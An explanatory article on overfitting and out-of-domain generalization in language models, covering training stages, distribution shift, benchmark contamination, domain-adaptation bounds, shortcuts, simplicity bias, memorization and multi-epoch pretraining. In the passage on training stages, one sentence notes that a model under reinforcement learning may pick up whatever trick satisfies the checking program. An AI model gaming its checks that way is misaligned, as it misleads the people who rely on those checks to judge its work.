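# Out-of-domain generalization and overfitting in pretrained language models

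## What overfitting and out-of-domain failure mean for a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large collection of writing well. People then use it to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Generalization means doing well on material that was not in that collection. Overfitting is a failure to generalize in which the weights come to reflect features of the training examples that do not hold for the examples later used to judge the model. The training distribution is the range of text or tasks, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. Material from that range is in-domain, while material that differs from it in subject, answers, wording or task is out-of-domain, which many papers call "out-of-distribution" or OOD.

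A card game gives a simple case. The player gets four cards and must combine their values into an expression that equals 24. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reworked an earlier experiment from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on games in which jack, queen and king all count as 10. Under that rule the model solved 71% of games. When the prompt said that face cards count as 5, it solved none. When the researchers kept the new prompt but graded by the old rule, the score was 68%. So the arithmetic still worked, and the model simply went on counting a king as 10. (A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not show this pattern: it solved 23% under the new rule and almost nothing by the old one.)

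### The stages of training, and where a model can overfit

The card-game training came at the end of a long process. Olmo 3 is a convenient example of the whole process because the Allen Institute for AI published the model's data for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus from the tokens before it. For example, training raises the probability of "Ulaanbaatar" after "The capital of Mongolia is". Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web text and scientific PDFs. The developers then trained it on another 100 billion tokens with a larger share of code, mathematics and question answering, a stage they call midtraining.

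In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. For a question $x$ with reference answer $y^*$, training minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that answer. The 10,000 solved card games that Lin and colleagues used to train their models are an example of such data.

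In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating a supplied answer. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to one algebra problem. A program checks which solutions reach the right number, and training makes those more likely. Training maximizes the expected reward $r(x, y)$ over the model's own answers $y$ to a prompt $x$.

Prompting changes no weights at all. A user types an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text.

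A model can overfit at any stage that changes its weights. In pretraining it may come to recite a page that occurs thousands of times in the corpus. In supervised fine-tuning it may tie its answers to the one prompt template that every example shared, and in RL it may pick up whatever trick satisfies the checking program. Prompting fits nothing, so it cannot overfit in this sense, although it is where the damage shows. (A person who tries fifty prompts and keeps whichever scores best on a test has overfitted the prompt to the test, but that is the person's doing.)

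The late stages of training are much smaller than the first. For Olmo 3, everything after midtraining and long-document training came to 45 billion tokens, about 0.7% of the total, according to the token counts in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). As the card game shows, a small last stage can still determine how a model behaves.

The claim that "the model had never seen this" is also ambiguous unless it specifies the stage of training. A king worth 5 is new relative to the fine-tuning games, but Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included similar rules, because the web has many card games with odd scoring. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) therefore records which stages the data differs between for each of the 619 experiments it reviews.

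### Two senses of overfitting

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when its error is low on the training examples and high on held-out examples from the same source. The usual check is to divide a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Language researchers used this check for decades, and scores on such tests rose fast. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, they rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Hupkes and colleagues describe many later studies in which models with excellent scores on random splits failed on test data from a different source.

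Out-of-domain failure, the subject here, means that a model does well on held-out data from the same source as its training data but poorly on data from other sources. It differs from overfitting, and a model can easily show one without the other. The accuracies below are invented.

| Model | Training examples | Held-out, same source | New material, equally hard | Textbook gap | Generalization gap |
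|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 70% | 67% | 29 points | 3 points |
| B | 92% | 91% | 48% | 1 point | 43 points |
| C | 62% | 61% | 59% | 1 point | 2 points |

Model A overfits in the textbook sense. Model B passes the textbook check almost perfectly but loses nearly half its accuracy on new material. Model C is equally mediocre everywhere, which indicates ordinary error rather than overfitting in either sense.

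This comparison depends on the old and new questions being equally hard. If the new ones were harder, difficulty alone might explain model B's 43 points, and much of the disagreement about particular experiments is over this possibility. One also cannot infer the generalization gap from the in-domain score, and a better in-domain score does not guarantee a better out-of-domain score. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain performance can be a straight line, a bent line or a V, depending on the task, the model's size and the length of training.

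"Overfitting" is commonly used in a wider sense that includes model B's failure. The term fits because the model relied on "a king is 10", which was reliable only in the training games. Some researchers would instead say that the model learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but has no lasting connection with it. This view has some merit, since model B learned its source correctly and the source was too narrow.

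### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Statisticians describe a set of examples by the joint probability $p(x, y)$ of inputs and right answers, which factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

A shift is a difference in $p(x, y)$ between training and use, and its name depends on which factor changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the distribution of correct outputs for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, developers might train a translation system on edited prose, and users might then give it internet forum posts. The posts contain different kinds of sentences, but the correct translation of any given sentence hasn't changed.

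In label shift, the frequency of each answer, $p(y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a filter might catch 90% of abusive comments and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If half the comments in its training set are abusive, nine out of ten flags are correct. On a forum where one comment in a hundred is abusive, only one flag in twelve is correct, even though the filter's two rates haven't changed.

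In concept shift, the same input has a different correct answer in the new setting, so $p(y \mid x)$ differs. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. (They call this case "label shift", but the meaning of that term varies between papers.) They also describe the standard remedy, which is to add the missing context to the input. Once the text says which product the review is about, the contradiction disappears, leaving at most a covariate shift.

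The card game applies this remedy by stating in the prompt what a king is worth. If the input is the whole prompt, no right answer has changed and the shift is only covariate. But for a model that ignores the rule, the input is just the cards, and the same four cards now have a different solution. The rule never varied during training, so stating it was useless there. The same risk seems to apply to instructions in general, which help a model only if they were useful during its training.

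### New subject matter, new answers, new tasks

These statistical terms are precise but awkward to apply to a chatbot, whose input can be nearly any text. It is easier to ask what is new about a given question.

The subject matter may be new while the task and the kind of answer stay familiar. For example, a model that has learned to find the notice period in leases for flats may be asked to find one in a charter contract for a fishing boat.

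The correct answer may be new, either because it was never an answer in the training data or because it is absent from the usual set of options. For example, a model trained to sort complaints among five departments might get one that belongs to a sixth, which the prompt has just introduced. Even if the complaint is worded ordinarily, the task is hard because the model must produce an output that training never rewarded.

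The task or its format may also be new. An instruction variant changes only the rules, labels or output vocabulary in the prompt, as in the card game where kings count as 5. A puzzle with rules invented last week is a bigger change, because the model has no earlier version of the task to rely on.

A real question can be new in more than one way, as when a doctor asks about a disease first described after the model's training ended. If an experiment changes the subject, answer and format at once and the score drops, researchers can't tell which change caused the drop. They need to know because each cause has a different remedy.

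### Why "outside the training data" is hard to establish

The examples so far have assumed that someone knows what the training data contained, which is rarely true for a large pretrained model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on web-scale corpora has blurred the boundary between in-domain and out-of-domain. There are several reasons for this.

The best-known problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. A score on a contaminated test belongs under "training examples" in the table, not "new material". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, stresses that contamination need not involve exact copies and can also enter after pretraining. A clear case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. According to *Why SWE-bench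 Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to fifteen turns. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. Frontier models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then re-examined that benchmark too.

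Outsiders can seldom check whether a model's training data overlaps with the data used to test it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that the developers of only 9 of 30 models had published either the overlap or the data needed to compute it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and judged that none disclosed this overlap adequately. The descriptions of training data that companies do publish are very general. For example, Anthropic (2026) writes in its public summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers may meet "most forms of publicly available online data", which excludes very little.

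Access to the training data would not settle whether a test question is new to the model either. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches the full training data of an earlier Olmo model, 3.2 billion documents, in under five seconds on average, but it finds only word-for-word matches. A training example can reveal how to solve a test question without sharing a phrase with it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call an example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. The best of the standard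 filters removed 6.5% of these duplicates. The definition is broad, and a web-sized corpus is likely to explain somewhere how to flatten a nested list, which is one of the MBPP exercises. For elementary tasks, there may be no test questions without a semantic duplicate in the training data.

Searching the training data also cannot settle how different a question must be to count as outside it. Nearly every long sentence is new as a string of words, even though nearly all of its words appear in the training data. The answer therefore depends on the level at which researchers choose to compare the two. Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that assumed their test data were new without making this comparison. They label these cases "assumed shift", and the share of such cases was growing.

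Researchers have several ways around this difficulty, each with a drawback. Theorists can specify a training distribution and prove what a learner can do outside it. Experimenters can control the training data almost as closely by using a small model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, starts from a model trained only on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories presumably contain no spelling mistakes, so a typo in the input is new to the model almost by construction. It is an open question how far such results carry over to models trained on vastly more data.

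Fine-tuning experiments control only the training that comes after pretraining, and the pretraining corpus remains unknown. Since the models before and after fine-tuning share the same pretraining, a change in behaviour must come from the added training. But not knowing the earlier data can still lead researchers to misinterpret the results. Ettinger and colleagues point to RL experiments in which meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones, and suggest this may be because earlier training data already contained the test. Open corpora such as Olmo's are valuable partly because they let researchers sort test questions by how closely the training text resembles them, within the limits of the search.

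Other methods need no access to the training corpus. Researchers can reword a known problem, change its numbers or alter its answer options, and compare the model's score with its score on the original. If the score falls even though the new version is no harder, the original score depended partly on familiarity with the problem. Researchers can also invent a task that is unlikely to exist anywhere, or check whether the network's internal activity differs on unfamiliar input. Finally, they can observe models working on open research problems. No corpus contains a solution that nobody has found, though it may well contain most of the methods the solution needs.

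## What theory says about data unlike the training data

Statistical theory justifies trusting a test score when the test questions come from the same source as those the model will face later. Several results extend beyond that case, but each needs an extra assumption that is usually hard to justify for a language model.

### New questions from the same source

Take a fixed rule $h$ for answering questions. Let $\varepsilon(h)$ be its true error, the probability that it answers a random question from some source wrongly. Let $\hat\varepsilon(h)$ be the share it gets wrong in a sample of $n$ independent questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

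$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\varepsilon(h)-\varepsilon(h)|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With 10,000 questions, the chance of a difference of two points or more is below 0.07%. This is why held-out tests work.

Training error is trickier, because training selects a rule for doing well on those very examples. The simplest repair is to require the inequality for every candidate rule at once. With $K$ candidates, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most $K$ times larger. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of them satisfy

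$$|\hat\varepsilon(h)-\varepsilon(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, that is about three percentage points. For infinite families of rules, theorists replace $\ln K$ with a term based on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Such bounds are far too pessimistic for large neural networks, but some newer ones do better. *Beyond the Black Box* reviews a bound that depends on how compactly the trained models can be encoded, regardless of how many weights they have.

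The proof uses the phrase "the same distribution" at only one step. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, and the expected error on a sample is the true error on the distribution the sample came from. If later questions come from a different distribution, the proof still holds, but its conclusion applies only to the original one. More data from the original distribution only makes the estimate of the error on that distribution more precise.

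### A bound for two different sources

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how bad the error can get when the source changes. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Write $S$ for the training source, $T$ for the new one (the target), and $H$ for the family of rules the learner can choose from. Then for every rule $h$ in $H$,

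$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error on the training source, which an ordinary test measures.

The second is a distance between the sources. Any two rules in $H$ disagree at some rate on $S$ and at some rate on $T$, and the distance is twice the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of rules. It therefore depends on the family $H$ as well as on the texts. If no rule in $H$ uses punctuation, the distance between two sources that differ only in punctuation is zero.

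The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of errors on $S$ and $T$ that any single rule in $H$ achieves. It is large when the right answers change between $S$ and $T$ so that no rule in $H$ can fit both.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the distance, their disagreement rate on the target is at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ higher than on the training source. On the training source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound.

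Suppose a program trained to classify book reviews as positive or negative has 8% error on them, and someone then uses it on kitchenware reviews. Suppose also that half the distance between the two kinds of review is 0.15, and that the best single rule for both gets 2% of book reviews and 3% of kitchenware reviews wrong. The program's error on kitchenware reviews is then at most 8 + 15 + 5 = 28%. If half the distance were 0.45, the limit would be 58%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

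Real cases tend to look like the second one. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and simple rules that weigh 1,600 words and word pairs. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half. Even that estimate was too low in principle, because computing the exact distance is intractable for such rules. They left out of their experiments a further term, which covers the error from estimating the distance on a limited sample. With 5,000 reviews per product type and 95% confidence, this term comes to about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each type. Estimating $\lambda$ also requires labelled examples from the target, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that having these would make it unnecessary to rely on the other source at all.

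The theory ranked the training sources correctly, since programs trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing. With values assumed to be typical of these reviews, the bound is lowest when a learner with at least about 3,130 labelled examples from the target ignores the other source, however much other data is available.

A deeper reason for the looseness is that the bound is the same for any two rules with equal training error, even if one does much better on the new data. In a yes-or-no version of the card game from the first section, the task is to judge whether a proposed expression makes 24. One rule always counts a king as 10, and another counts it as whatever the prompt says. Kings are always worth 10 in training, so the rules never disagree there. Suppose that in the new games kings are worth 5 and every proposed expression is right under exactly one of the two values.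 The rules then always disagree, so half the distance is 1, its maximum. Both rules have zero training error, and $\lambda$ is also zero because the second rule is right everywhere. The bound is therefore 100% for both rules, which matches the first rule's actual error but is useless for the second, which makes no errors.

A large network can represent so many functions that, for nearly any recognizably new kind of text, they include two rules that agree on the training text and disagree on the new text. The bound then does not rule out total failure, and performance on the new text depends on which of the two rules training produces.

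### Many functions with the same training loss

The training data don't settle that question. Many functions fit them equally well and disagree elsewhere, a situation called underdetermination. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, study it with a tiny artificial language. Every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Here are two rules for finishing a string once it contains a b:

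- The balance rule adds whichever letter is in short supply until the counts match, then stops.
- The first-run rule counts the a's at the very start and adds b's until the string has that many.

| Prompt | Occurs in training? | Balance rule adds | First-run rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab | yes | b | b |
| aaaab | yes | bbb | bbb |
| aabaa | no | bbb | b |
| bbaab | no | a | nothing |

The rules agree on every string in the language, however long. The expected loss of a model $q$ is $-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of string $x$ in training. Strings with $p(x)=0$ add nothing to this loss, so even infinite training data provides no evidence for one rule over the other.

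Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on this language, then gave it every eight-letter prompt that cannot begin a valid string. Averaged over 20 training runs, it finished 43.7% of them with matching counts. They also trained two comparison models with extra examples of how to finish invalid prompts. The model given helpful examples balanced 83% of the prompts, and the model given bad examples balanced none. All three models had validation losses between 0.020 and 0.022. The extra examples make the comparison between models unfair, but the results show that a low loss is compatible with almost any behaviour on such prompts.

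One might object that natural language has no strict grammar, and that nearly every string has some small probability. Infinite data would then settle everything. But a very rare kind of prompt has almost no effect on the loss. The same paper considers prompts that contain worked examples followed by a new question. It starts from a model that answers these correctly and alters it on strings of this form only, making its second choice slightly more likely than its first. The altered model now answers wrongly. Yet its expected loss rises by at most about $\log 2$ times the probability of such strings, and this probability shrinks exponentially as the number of worked examples grows. If such prompts made up one string in a billion, the loss would rise by less than $10^{-9}$, which no validation set could detect. (The proof assumes a simplified statistical model of text. It also shows only that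 the bad model exists, and training might never produce it.)

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a practical version of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the daily transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, case counts reveal only their growth rate, $\beta-1/D$. A disease with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta=1.2$ and $D=1$. Even perfect data from the first weeks could not distinguish the two, but if left unchecked, the first would infect about 30% of the population at its peak and the second about 1.5%.

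Language models that score almost the same on data like their training data can score very differently on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's early language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. On held-out data of the same kind, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences with subject and object swapped ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0% and 66.2%. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment, pretraining the model five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times, and found that the random seed used in pretraining also mattered. Ordinary test scores barely predicted which models would do well on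 a related set of trick sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

Testing one trained model once gives evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about its design or training method. BERT is tiny by current standards, and few groups can afford to pretrain a frontier model five times to see how much the results vary.

### Shortcuts

The function that training selects may rely on a shortcut, as in the card game. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A simple network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell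 to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. The pictures alone don't show that shape is the right rule, and people know it only because they know what the task is for. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe such cases as generalization in an unintended direction, since the network did apply its rule to new pictures, but the rule was the wrong one.

A program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the share of patients with the disease differs between hospitals. Similarly, the language model BERT beat chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset partly by checking for the word "not".

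Shortcuts arise in two ways. Sometimes the shortcut carries information that the intended features lack. D'Amour and colleagues mention skin photographs on which doctors had drawn ink around suspicious spots. The ink reflects a doctor's judgment, which may draw on facts outside the picture, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. Every training run will then tend to have the same flaw, and removing it loses some accuracy on data from the training source. In other cases, the intended rule would have scored just as well, but training happened to select another. The flaw may then vary from run to run, and one can in principle remove it without losing accuracy. The card game is an example of this second kind, because a model that read the prompt would have solved the training games equally well.

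### The preference for simple functions

Language models fail on new material far less often than they would if nothing determined how they extend beyond their training data. The standard explanation is that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data, rather than choosing at random. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and simple rules often extend correctly. The transformer that balanced 43.7% of the invalid prompts did so even though its loss gave it no incentive to balance any.

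Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this reply in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*. They choose a measure of complexity $R$ and have the learner minimize its training loss plus a small multiple of $R$. Suppose that, of all the rules that fit the training source perfectly, the true rule has the lowest $R$ by a fixed margin. Then, without any examples from the new source, the learner's excess error there shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

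A small experiment supports the idea. The researchers trained a network to copy its input, three numbers, using points near four corners of a cube, and it also copied correctly near the other four. They then trained other networks to copy near the first four corners and give wrong outputs near the rest. These networks ended up with larger weights, and weight size is a common measure of complexity. This is limited evidence, because copying is an extremely simple task and the comparison networks had extra examples to fit. The theorem itself also assumes the point in dispute, that the true rule is the simplest one that fits.

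The assumption looks false in the card game, because the rule "a king is 10" seems simpler than "find the value of a king in the prompt and use it". A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the shortcut.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes an account of when simplicity helps and when it hurts, treating learning as compression. Each rule has a total length in bits, made up of the bits needed to describe the rule once and the extra bits needed for each example because the rule's predictions are imperfect. The learner ends up with the rule that has the lowest total. The figures below are invented to illustrate this with the X-ray program.

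| Rule | Description | Extra bits per scan | Total, 1,000 scans | Total, 20,000 scans | Total, 200,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the metal token | 100 bits | 0.3 | 400 | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Look at the lungs | 1,000 bits | 0.1 | 1,100 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Look at the lungs and identify each scanner | 10,000 bits | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Below 4,500 scans, the token is the most efficient rule. Between 4,500 and 90,000, the learner uses only the lungs, which also works at a new hospital. Above 90,000, learning the quirks of every scanner in the training set becomes worthwhile, but these are useless elsewhere. More data therefore first improves performance at a new hospital and then worsens it. Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a hidden watermark, and the networks switched between features much as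 the theory predicts. They did not test whether language models do the same.

The account also suggests why some shortcuts persist however long a model is trained. If kings are worth 10 in every training game, the rule "a king is 10" never causes an error. A million more such games would never give the longer rule an advantage, but games with varied rules might do so quickly.

Simplicity is also relative to the learner. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment with a's and b's to six artificial languages and five network designs, and no design was best overall. The transformer did best on the languages with matching counts or brackets, but badly on one that requires an even number of a's, a rule that a person can state in a few words. On prompts that broke that language's other rule, it kept the number even 45% of the time,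 below the 50% expected by chance, and its results varied greatly between training runs. The LSTM, an older design, kept the number even 86% of the time. The transformer also did badly on valid prompts in this language, so its problem was not purely a failure to extend the rule. Mészáros and colleagues propose that a rational learner should extend the simplest theory consistent with its data, but their formal version of this cannot be computed, and which theory is simplest still depends on the language used to write the theories down.

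For a pretrained model, that language presumably includes everything it has already learned. A model that has read thousands of rulebooks may need only a small change to start following stated rules, whereas an untrained network would have to learn to do so from scratch. This would help explain why pretrained models often generalize well from little fine-tuning. Nobody can measure how large a change a large model will need before training it, so the argument is much more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

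### What a proof can settle

A proof can show, without training a network, that failure is possible. For example, strings like aabb don't determine how to continue aabaa, and a model with nearly perfect loss could still mishandle a rare kind of prompt. A proof can also rule out failure if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, if the two distributions are close and one rule works well on both, or if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data. The first condition is usually false for a chatbot. Checking either of the others generally requires labelled examples of the new data, which could be used to measure the error directly.

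Researchers have to run experiments to find out which of the permitted functions a particular training run will produce. In the language of a's and b's, the loss was compatible with a model that balances none of the invalid prompts and with one that balances them all. Reizinger and colleagues got the figure of 43.7% by training the network 20 times and counting how many of the invalid prompts it balanced.

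## Overfitting during pretraining

In large-scale pretraining, the gap between training loss and held-out loss is usually small, even though a network with millions or billions of weights can fit a small dataset perfectly. The gap is small mainly because the model trains on most of the corpus only about once. Training software computes the loss on each batch before it adjusts the weights to fit that batch. If the text is new, this is already a held-out loss, and it falls only if what the model learned from earlier text also helps with later text.

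The gap returns when developers repeat the data or use a model that is large relative to the amount of data. Very long training causes a different problem, which shows up only after fine-tuning.

### How much a model can memorize

Even after a single pass over its training data, a model might retain enough detail to do better on text it has seen than on new text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings to measure how much they can store. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Seeing one string doesn't help predict another, so a model can beat random guessing only by memorizing.

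A token drawn from 2,048 equally likely options carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a string carries 704 bits and a set of $N$ strings carries $704N$. A trained model that assigns probability $p(x_i)$ to string $x_i$ can compress the set to $-\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i)$ bits. The saving is the amount memorized:

$$\text{bits memorized} = 704N + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i)$$

For small $N$, the model memorizes everything. As $N$ grows, the total amount it memorizes levels off, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters (weights), the capacity was 25.1 million bits (about 3.1 megabytes), or 3.65 bits per parameter. That is enough to store roughly 35,700 of the random strings.

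Across 16 model shapes, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. But capacity depends on what the model memorizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the capacity of its own transformers at about 0.8 bits per parameter when they memorize random labels.

If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for much larger models, an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 29 billion bits. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model could store the wording of at most a tiny part of its corpus.

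Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with deduplicated real text. Held-out loss rose as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room left to store individual examples can improve only by storing what the examples have in common. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the drop in loss coincides with the data exceeding the model's capacity.

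They also tried to guess from a model's loss on a text whether the text had been in its training set. This works only if the loss is lower on training text than on other text, so it directly tests for textbook overfitting. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 19 million short sequences, the guesses scored 96, where chance is 50. With 171 million sequences, the score fell to 55. Their fitted formula predicts that guesses about an average text will be no better than chance at 100 or more training tokens per parameter, a ratio that current models generally exceed. Passages that occur many times in a corpus are an exception, and *Beyond the Black Box* describes evidence that removing duplicates reduces verbatim recall.

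### Training for many epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), developers trained most early large language models for a single epoch, and researchers at the time warned that repeating data caused memorization. But developers are running short of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples.

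In the best-known early result, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on repeated text for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. In their formula, further epochs help less and less but never hurt. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 paper acknowledges this limitation and excludes most of the overfitted runs from the fit.

Later experiments show the harm clearly. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Validation loss, the loss on held-out text, was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a more severe case, in a 134-million-parameter model trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its validation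 loss reached a minimum of 4.97 after about five epochs and rose to 7.80 after 32. Loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so the typical value of $p$ fell by a factor of 17.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how many fresh tokens each repeated token is worth in training. For example, if two epochs on 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch on 1.9 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.9 fresh tokens. In models of 23 to 361 million parameters, the measured value for a second epoch was between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after four or five epochs when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

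They also compared repeated runs with runs on an equal number of fresh tokens. For $R$ epochs over $U$ unique tokens with $N$ parameters, the extra loss was approximately

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

in bits per byte of text. Take a model with 300 million parameters and five epochs. On 0.5 billion unique tokens, $z$ is 2.4 and repetition costs about 0.05 bits per byte. On 5 billion tokens the cost is about 0.004. The formula treats repetition and model size as parts of one problem, because doubling the model on a fixed corpus costs as much as doubling the number of extra epochs.

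This helps reconcile the different recommendations. With the corpus fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it barely changed when the corpus grew with the model. The formula leaves out the arrangement of the repeats, which also matters. Repeating one portion of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, with every count unchanged.

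### What regularization achieves

Regularization is any change to training that discourages overfitting. A common form is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so that a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps it large. Kim and colleagues tested it on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training for too many epochs raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even after they tuned the number of epochs. The best weight decay for these two sizes was 3.2, about thirty times the usual value. When they tuned weight decay, number of epochs and learning rate, each larger model did better than the last.

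They gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling.

| Training on the same 200 million tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Best result with the usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| One 300M-parameter model, tuned weight decay | 3.57 |
| Eight 300M-parameter models, averaged | 3.32 |
| One 300M-parameter model trained partly on text from those eight | 3.36 |

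Kim and colleagues extrapolated to unlimited model size and got a loss of 3.43 for a single model and 3.17 for an ensemble of an unlimited number of such models. These limits are less certain than the measured losses. Their best actual ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. They estimate, without extrapolating to unlimited size, that the usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

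Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for why averaging helps. Let $C_{\text{self}}$ be one model's expected squared error, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. The expected error of $E$ averaged models is then

$$C_{\text{cross}}+\frac{C_{\text{self}}-C_{\text{cross}}}{E}$$

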